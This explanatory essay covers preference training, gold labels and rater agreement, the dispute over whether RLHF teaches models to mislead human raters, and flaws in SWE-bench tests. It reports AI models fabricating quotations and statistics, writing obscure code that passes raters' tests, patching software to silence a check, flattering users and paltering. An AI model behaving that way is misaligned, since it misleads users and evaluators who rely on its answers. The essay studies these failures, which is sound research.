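# Checking preference-trained AI against ground truth, and the limits of gold labels in professional work

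## Approval, correctness and where gold labels come from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. This later stage is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The weakness of preference training is that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

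Evaluators measure how often a model is wrong by comparing its answers with answers they have reason to trust. The ground truth is the fact an answer should match. A gold label is the recorded answer that the evaluation treats as ground truth, and it may be wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes the two because nobody would need to label anything if the truth were available for every item.

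### From comparisons to a trained model

The method is older than today's chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The software used those choices to work out a reward function, a rule that scores any behaviour, and the robot practised to raise its score while the person judged more pairs. The robot needed about 900 choices, which the person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, which produced a clumsier flip.

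Language models go through the same three steps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. They then used its output as the score in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives two reasons for this arrangement. Having people score every attempt would cost too much, so a reward model stands in for them. People also give inconsistent marks, so researchers ask them which of two outputs is better.

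Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time when the gap is one unit, and about 88% when it is two. The formula does not account for correctness, so if raters pick a wrong answer over the right one 73% of the time, the wrong answer ends up with a reward one unit higher.

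Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect of the last step in an idealised case. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best trade-off multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If a model starts out giving the wrong answer and the right one equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give the wrong answer 73% of the time, just as often as raters prefer it. With β at 3, it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, well above the rate at which raters prefer it.

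They use "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief. To measure how often reward models favour it, they took factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer out of several then increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on whether the raters favour correction or agreement.

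When raters favour a wrong answer, it is mostly because judging tone takes less effort than checking facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 outputs and another group rate the overall quality of the same outputs. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most; factual errors lowered it far less. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write assertively, and crowdworkers overlooked more of the factual errors. The researchers measured this against their own careful annotations of 300 outputs, which they concede are not strictly unbiased. OpenAI had seen a cruder version of the problem in 2017, when a robot that should have grasped an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

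### Approval and correctness

Four quantities help measure the gap between approval and correctness. Correctness is the share of outputs that match the gold label. Approval is the share that human raters judge correct, or judge better when they compare two outputs. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. Rater error is the share of all outputs on which the rater's judgment differs from the gold label. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use all four in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in an experiment where approval rose after RLHF but correctness hardly changed.

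An invented example shows how they can come apart. A model answers 100 questions before preference training and the same 100 afterwards.

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by the gold labels | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers that raters accept | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 20 | 33 |
| Approval | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% (20 of 50) | 66% (33 of 50) |
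| Rater error | 30% (10 + 20) | 41% (8 + 33) |

A developer who looks only at the approval row would see a 15-point gain. Only a comparison with the gold labels shows that 13 of those points come from wrong answers that raters now accept. This conclusion depends on the labels being correct. If they are wrong about those answers, the same results could mean that the model improved and raters recognized the improvement.

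### What stands behind a gold label

In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every ground truth is a human construction, because someone has to decide what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. In one of their examples, a program sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The investigators merged the 14 types into 5, trained a new classifier on the same pixels, and reached 92%. Neither set is the true one, and how useful each is depends on what the people planning a rover landing need to tell apart.

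Even so, some labels are much harder to dispute than others, depending on what a person could appeal to when challenging them.

A formal proof or a calculation gives the firmest support for a gold label, since anyone can repeat it and a computer can often check it. Errors can still occur when someone copies the result wrongly into the answer key, or when the formal statement differs from the problem its writer had in mind. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a proof checker or automatic test rewards bad answers, someone has specified it wrongly, whereas a skewed preference reward may accurately record what raters like.

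In programming, gold labels usually come from running tests. Wen and colleagues used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. It may still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Sound programs can also be marked wrong, because a test may check for something the problem didn't require.

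Some answers become known later, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a patient is alive after a year, but only if someone observes the outcome. Högberg and colleagues mention a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if images showed the same spot before and after the impact, so some new craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because there was no earlier picture. A medical study that stops following its patients after two years similarly misses anything that happens to them later. People also act on forecasts. If doctors treat a patient in time to prevent a heart attack, a forecast that rightly warned of it will look wrong.

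A stronger test can settle cases that a weaker one leaves uncertain. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports that up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States go unnoticed on the first mammogram, and that professional standards therefore suggest further imaging, a biopsy or long-term patient records. A biopsy is much better evidence than an X-ray image, but the needle can miss the tumour and the pathologist can misread the tissue. A worse problem is that doctors mostly biopsy patients they already suspect have cancer, so overlooked cancers are the least likely to be labelled correctly.

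An authoritative document (a statute, a clinical guideline, a reference work) can be out of date, or the person who wrote the label may have misread it. Experts may also use different documents to make the same judgment. Radiologists judge the age of a child's skeleton by comparing an X-ray of the hand with the pictures in an atlas. Lebovitz and colleagues report that physicians use different atlases, even within one hospital, so a child's "true" bone age depends partly on which atlas is used.

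The remaining basis for a gold label is agreement among experts, which is reasonable support when they can all go back to the same evidence. The gold labels in QuALITY, a reading test built on long passages, come from three to five readers who had no time limit, and anyone who doubts a label can reread the passage. Agreement offers less support when experts outline a brain tumour on a scan, where Lebovitz and colleagues found no single agreed method and little prospect that another test would make anyone more certain.

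Researchers spent 11 months in the radiology department of one American hospital while its managers assessed five AI tools, including ones for tumours, bone age and mammograms. All five were highly accurate against expert labels, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out. The researchers suggest that this was because the labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how experts handle their own uncertainty in practice. Five tools in one hospital in 2019 cannot establish how common such disappointments are, but they show that a tool can score highly against expert opinion and still perform poorly on the ward.

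### Measuring agreement

When labels rest on expert judgment, evaluators usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same judgment. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) use a hypothetical case to explain how it is measured. Two obstetricians each look at 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour and call each one normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal. Only the second obstetrician calls the other 3 abnormal. Their raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

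Some of that would occur by luck. The first obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second 45%. If both handed out their verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement rises above that level, as a share of the distance it could have risen:

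κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works the same way, but it assumes the raters share one overall rate of "abnormal" verdicts and corrects for small samples.

Raw agreement overstates raters' reliability most when nearly every case belongs in one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records and agreed 97% of the time on one item. Multi-rater kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.027 for that item. Two people who tick "yes" at random 98.5% of the time will also agree on about 97% of cases. A low kappa of this sort does not prove that the raters were careless, because they had almost no chance to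 show they could tell one category from the other.

The adjectives often attached to kappa values deserve little weight. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents two scales for interpreting them. A kappa of 0.69 is "substantial" agreement on the widely used Landis and Koch scale but "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one. Landis and Koch themselves called their cut-offs arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. No version of kappa can detect an error that all the raters share. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they all misunderstand the concept in the same way, and note that some researchers call a majority-vote label a "silver label" to distinguish it from a gold one.

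### Why raters disagree

The obstetricians may have differed on the three recordings for several reasons. The first obstetrician may have overlooked a dip in the heart rate, which would be a rater's mistake. The recording may have been too short, or lacked a deciding fact about the mother, so that both were guessing from incomplete information. Or they may have seen the same dip and known the same facts but drawn the line between normal and abnormal in different places, in which case there may be no single right answer to record.

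Kappa is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Adjudication, which settles a disagreement between raters by discussion or by calling in a further expert, works well for mistakes because a second look or a discussion will usually expose them. If information is missing, the remedy is clearer instructions or a fuller record, or dropping the item if neither is available. If the question has no single right answer, adjudication still produces a label, but that label mainly records who prevailed. Harvey and colleagues, who divide the causes more finely, cite managers of labelling projects who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when the task was more likely at fault.

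The causes of disagreement between annotators vary widely from one project to another. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) reports on a team that checked whether research papers described the origin of their labels. Most disagreements within the team arose because one reader had spotted a passage that the others had missed. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined labels for names of people, places and organisations, and attributed 10.5% of the disagreements in an English sample to annotator error, compared with 41.5% in a Danish sample and 67.2% in a Bavarian one. It attributed the rest to ambiguous text and changes in the labelling guidelines. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgment, and the assessors found it hardest to decide whether an annotator had lacked background knowledge or the text had lacked context.

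Asking the same person twice helps to separate the causes, since a settled opinion usually recurs and a careless slip usually doesn't. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that ambiguous items were associated with more errors when measured against a shared consensus label, but fewer when measured against each annotator's assessment of their own work. People were departing from the consensus on those items without thinking they were wrong.

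An evaluation that scores answers only as right or wrong can't account for ambiguity. Several of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single gold label for each one.

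## Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

If preference training makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, the effect should show up on questions that have known answers but are hard to check quickly. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for it in a reading test and programming problems. Raters accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. In December 2025, three other researchers published a reanalysis and argued that faults in the training code explain much of the reading-test result. The two groups disagree about what caused the scores and whether ordinary RLHF would produce the same ones, but neither questions the gold labels.

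### True correctness, human ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward reflects whether an answer is correct, which careful experts with unlimited time could establish. The human reward is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, usually provided by a reward model.

Training directly raises only the training reward. A model that exploits a weakness in the substitute for human judges, such as a tendency to score confident arguments highly, will earn more reward, but it may not win over real people, because it never receives their verdicts during training. In many earlier cases of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the intended task, the failure was obvious. One summarisation model trained on a simple automatic score, for example, wrote barely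 readable summaries. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could exploit the substitute in ways that also fooled people.

The reading test used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). From each question's four options, the researchers kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes from the untimed readers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. Only the choice was graded, so a right choice backed by an invented quotation would still be marked correct. In the programming test, the model wrote a Python program for an APPS problem, and the program had to pass every unit test.

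The researchers tried two training rewards for the reading test. One came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply. The other came from a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.

No large set of human judgments of programs existed, so the researchers first watched how students checked programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. The results of this rule correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than the results of the full set of tests did (0.49).

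The researchers used two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model to imitate good examples, then compared it before and after reinforcement learning.

### What the raters accepted

Thirty-five people judged the reading answers. The researchers hired them through the freelance site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had begun with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything.

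Raters on the reading task had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0 to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They earned more money for correct verdicts. No rater judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced the answer. Each experiment used 250 questions.

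| Setting | Rise in approval | Rater error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so their rise can't be due to the trained model getting different questions wrong.

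Wen and colleagues don't divide the rise in approval between right and wrong answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Accepting an extra answer always raises approval, but it raises rater error if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. So if correctness stays level, the number of extra wrong answers accepted per 100 is half the sum of the rises in approval and rater error. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. Under the general reward, it is about 8, out of a 9.4-point rise in approval. Under the task-specific reward, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. Their error rate ended at 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

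The effect was widespread, not the result of a few gullible raters. Error rose for 71% of raters in the reading task with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% in programming. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, since it comes from only ten people and its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if training had no effect) was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

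As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the substitute and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the substitute. On the reading test, raters often marked these answers "unsure", because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it. The large rise in false positives therefore depended on the flawed reward and did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

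### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer, and the model might begin by arguing for option A and end by arguing for B. After training, its arguments were more coherent. In one case, when asked about the effect of moving money into open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up economic statistics in quotation marks, and a rater accepted the answer because of the statistics. Raters were also more often 100% confident in wrong reading answers after training.

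In programming, the trained model's faulty programs passed tests that raters wrote, sometimes all three to five of them, although the model had never seen those tests. The untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. This could happen even when the trained model's program was worse. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but every test its rater wrote, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but quickly failed its rater's tests.

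The faulty programs had also become harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions and more tangled branches and loops, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. And they were less likely to contain the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to catch the misleading outputs with a detector that works on a model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code. On the misleading outputs, Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing. Testing the detector only on the deliberately built model would not have revealed this failure.

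### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, had planned to build on this work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the reading test under the general reward with the original code and reproduced the original pattern: the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter nearly every time, answering A in about 98% of cases in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't known.

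A model that always answers B will score about 50% if B is correct half the time, so the correctness score did not reveal the problem. Chandna and colleagues found a likely explanation in the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, roughly the first tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was necessary, but far less than this.

To find out how much the cuts mattered, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It evidently understood the full stories, since it could answer 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions from them. The reanalysis reports no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts on the shortened stories, and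 the instructions set a strict test by asking for enough evidence to reach the answer "unambiguously". But even if GPT-4o was much too strict, most of the questions would still be unanswerable from the shortened stories.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They therefore couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could only favour arguments that resembled good ones. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story. Training thus rewarded plausible arguments from a model that usually had no way to work out the right answer.

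Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their complaint that the original paper mentions none of this. An appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the same list also omits the passage for the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

### What happened with the stories restored

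Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which couldn't take in the longer stories, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered and the reward model received notes on which quotations really appeared in the story.

| Run (reading test, general reward) | Story given to the model | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy before and after training |
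|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | First 482 tokens | None | about 52% → about 50% |
| New model and instructions, cuts put back | Shortened | None | stayed near chance |
| New model and instructions, full stories | Whole | Whole | 49% → 72% |

With all three changes, training raised both reward and accuracy. Accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during the run, according to an appendix. The model also stopped favouring one letter.

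The middle row is an ablation, a run that removes one change to measure its effect. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain to 72%. But the run no longer showed reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Either the new model or the new instructions must have stopped the fall, but they didn't test the two separately.

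This result counts against both the original study and the reanalysis. The original pattern is fragile if it disappears when someone changes the model or rewords the instructions. But the reanalysis claims in its summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing stories, and the ablation contradicts that claim because reintroducing the faults didn't bring back the reward hacking.

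Their definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported, which was that approval rose while correctness barely changed. Correctness doesn't have to fall for that to happen. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance may well be learning to argue better for wrong answers. Only human raters could determine whether the model in the ablation had done so, and the reanalysis used none.

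For the same reason, an accuracy of 72% doesn't show how convincing the wrong answers are. Suppose raters still accepted 70% of wrong answers, as they did after training under the general reward. If 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, raters would accept 35 wrong answers. If 28 were wrong, they would accept about 20. Users would be better off, even though each wrong answer would be as convincing as before.

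Chandna and colleagues also did not test the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason it would avoid the same problem. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their university budget allowed one run at a time.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training either, but they examined its code and found that it cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could itself push a model to write dense, unreadable programs, and Wen and colleagues had taken such programs as a sign of misleading behaviour. Still, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result.

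### The original authors' reply

The reanalysis includes a response from the team that ran the original experiment. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article, and they point to earlier debate experiments on QuALITY in which the judges also lacked the passage. They defend the shortened stories by saying that common training software also cuts long inputs. They add that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't.

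They also defend the word "unintended" on the grounds that they never told the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using a flawed reward doesn't make an experiment a deliberate attempt to produce bad behaviour, because every reward that stands in for human judgment has flaws. They concede that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

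The defence of the reward model is partly right, since professional raters often can't read every source. But in the earlier debate experiments, some judges heard two opposing arguments, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The raters in Wen and colleagues' own study had the passage, though only for three minutes. A reward model without the passage or a quotation checker is a much weaker judge than any of these people.

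The reply is less convincing for the shortened stories, because limited supervision is a reason to withhold evidence from the judge but not from the model that has to answer. A company that trained a model to answer questions about documents the model couldn't read would be making a mistake, even if the practice were common.

### What survives

The reanalysis didn't repeat the human measurements and gives no reason to doubt them. In all three settings, people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, and neither side disputes the gold labels used to identify those answers. A model can therefore learn from an automatic reward to mislead people whose judgments it never received.

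In the reading test, when neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence, training improves the argument but leaves the answer's accuracy at chance. This finding is narrower than the claim that standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, which the test does not support. The effect sizes shouldn't be applied to models trained with complete documents.

Programming is now the stronger half of the study, because its reward required a program to run and give the right output on two inputs, and most of the problem descriptions were complete. The result is still limited by the ten raters and the borderline p-value. The experiment also differs from RLHF because the researchers wrote the reward rule themselves, to imitate how students check code, instead of training a reward model on human preferences. It is therefore better evidence about the danger of training on too few tests than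 about preference training in the usual sense.

The time limits matter too. A 5,000-token passage is perhaps 3,700 words, which most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters with three minutes had to skim and rely on the argument. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other time limits or raters of different ability, so their false positive rates apply to hurried raters, and a patient reader might catch many more errors.

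Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that companies tuned on their users' reactions. (The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.) Their doubts are about hired annotators, who follow instructions and judge conversations that aren't their own. The disputed experiment alone is no longer enough to establish whether these differences make annotators much harder to mislead.

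### Evidence from other experiments

In a 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive writing, which supports one part of the argument. They reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, while the researchers marked them in 20.3%. For assertive outputs, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They agreed with one another least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are easy to spot.

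A reward model that learns from such ratings would undervalue accuracy even if it received every document in full. This is an independent reason to find the mechanism behind Wen and colleagues' hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't show how much training would exploit the weakness. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

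Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used a different test, TruthfulQA, to measure accuracy before and after preference training. Its 817 questions check whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the model chooses among four or five answers. They trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 40% would drop to 30%.

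Li and colleagues found that most of the fall came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated the replies people had preferred. The model learned from comparisons only afterwards, through reinforcement learning or a simpler method that doesn't need a separate reward model. The fall is therefore not direct evidence that preference training makes models less truthful. Imitating the preferred replies may simply have been a poor way to learn facts. Li and colleagues also didn't ask people to judge the answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the wrong ones had become more convincing.

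A more recent experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), did measure satisfaction and misleading language together, comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace conversations, all four tracked kinds of misleading language became more frequent. On political questions, vague "weasel" wording rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) each rose by about 4%.

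These figures come from a separate experiment that did not use QuALITY, and they fit the pattern Wen and colleagues described. But they do not measure correctness in the same sense. A paltering answer misleads without stating anything false, so an evaluation that only compared its statements with gold labels would mark it correct.

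## Software: when passing the tests is the gold label

The APPS tests that Wen and colleagues used check short programs written from scratch. Programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. SWE-bench, the best-known measure of whether a model can do that, is a set of tasks made from real bug reports. Its gold labels are tests that programmers wrote to confirm one particular repair. Researchers have found that these tests reject some correct repairs and accept some wrong ones, and that some of the answers were in models' training data.

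### From a bug report to a grade

*SWE-bench* takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a fault in a program opens an "issue" describing it. Someone writes a repair and submits it as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge into the program if they are satisfied. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

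For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It doesn't see the tests or the human repair, which evaluators call the gold patch. It has to write its own patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies this patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group, typically about 50 tests, passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken something else. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

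The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the gold patch changes about 33. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became the one AI companies usually quoted.

### A correct fix rejected and a wrong fix accepted

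Some unfair tests survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The gold patch happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file loads that function by name. If a model's working solution has no function with that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the solution counts as wrong.

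The opposite mistake occurred with sympy, an algebra program. With automatic simplification switched off, sympy rejected the point (1, 2) and reported that its coordinates were imaginary. A faulty check was treating real coordinates as imaginary, and the gold patch corrected it. An AI tool called CodeStory instead made sympy skip the check whenever simplification was off. The error message disappeared and the tests passed, but sympy would now also accept points with imaginary coordinates. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed this flaw with a new test that tried to create such a point.

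### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. It ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

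The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required specific details of how the repair was written, as in the pylint case. In 26, the tests checked for something the description left out. One of these came from a pull request that had repaired three faults in a sympy function, while the description covered only one. Models often fixed the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 had various other flaws.

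The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the error rate of the whole benchmark would take a representative sample, and OpenAI chose its sample by failure. Unfair tests cause failures, so they were bound to be more common among these problems than among the other 362. The minimum error rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4%, because 82 of the 500 problems would be flawed even if all the unaudited ones were sound.

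The true number of problems with overly strict tests may not be much higher than the audit found. o3 solved the other 362 problems consistently, which would be difficult if their tests required something the description didn't mention, unless o3 remembered the answer. The audit provides very little evidence about how many problems have overly lenient tests. Lenient tests help models pass, so most problems that have them would not have been in the sample.

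The minimum of 82 flawed problems also limits what a high score can show. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### How many wrong fixes pass

Wang and colleagues had already looked for lenient tests. They studied 877 patches from three AI tools, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find differences in behavior between the AI's patch and the gold patch, and it found them for 260 patches.

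A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong, because a new test may use an input that the issue never discussed or check for incidental behavior of the gold patch. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, Wang's team judged another 4 to be correct and left 51 as uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that lenient tests raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points, assuming that wrong patches were equally common among the suspicious patches they didn't inspect.

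In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They used GPT-5 to write faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then to write new tests that caught them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%.

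Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but their own checks give some reason for doubt. They read the new tests, found that those for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the gold patch, and corrected those tests. Their main example is also debatable. The issue was a request for Django, a program for building websites, to pass a database password by a different route. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches didn't, and they failed a new test that uses a number as the password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A careful engineer might well include the conversion, but OpenAI's reviewers could have classed the test as one that checks for something the description left out.

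### Answers the models had already seen

The issues, repairs and tests in SWE-bench are all public, so developers may collect them along with the rest of the web as training data, which evaluators call contamination. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff had identified as almost impossible. One required a setting named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding a setting of that name around version 4.1. An unfair test like this can reward a model for remembering the answer.

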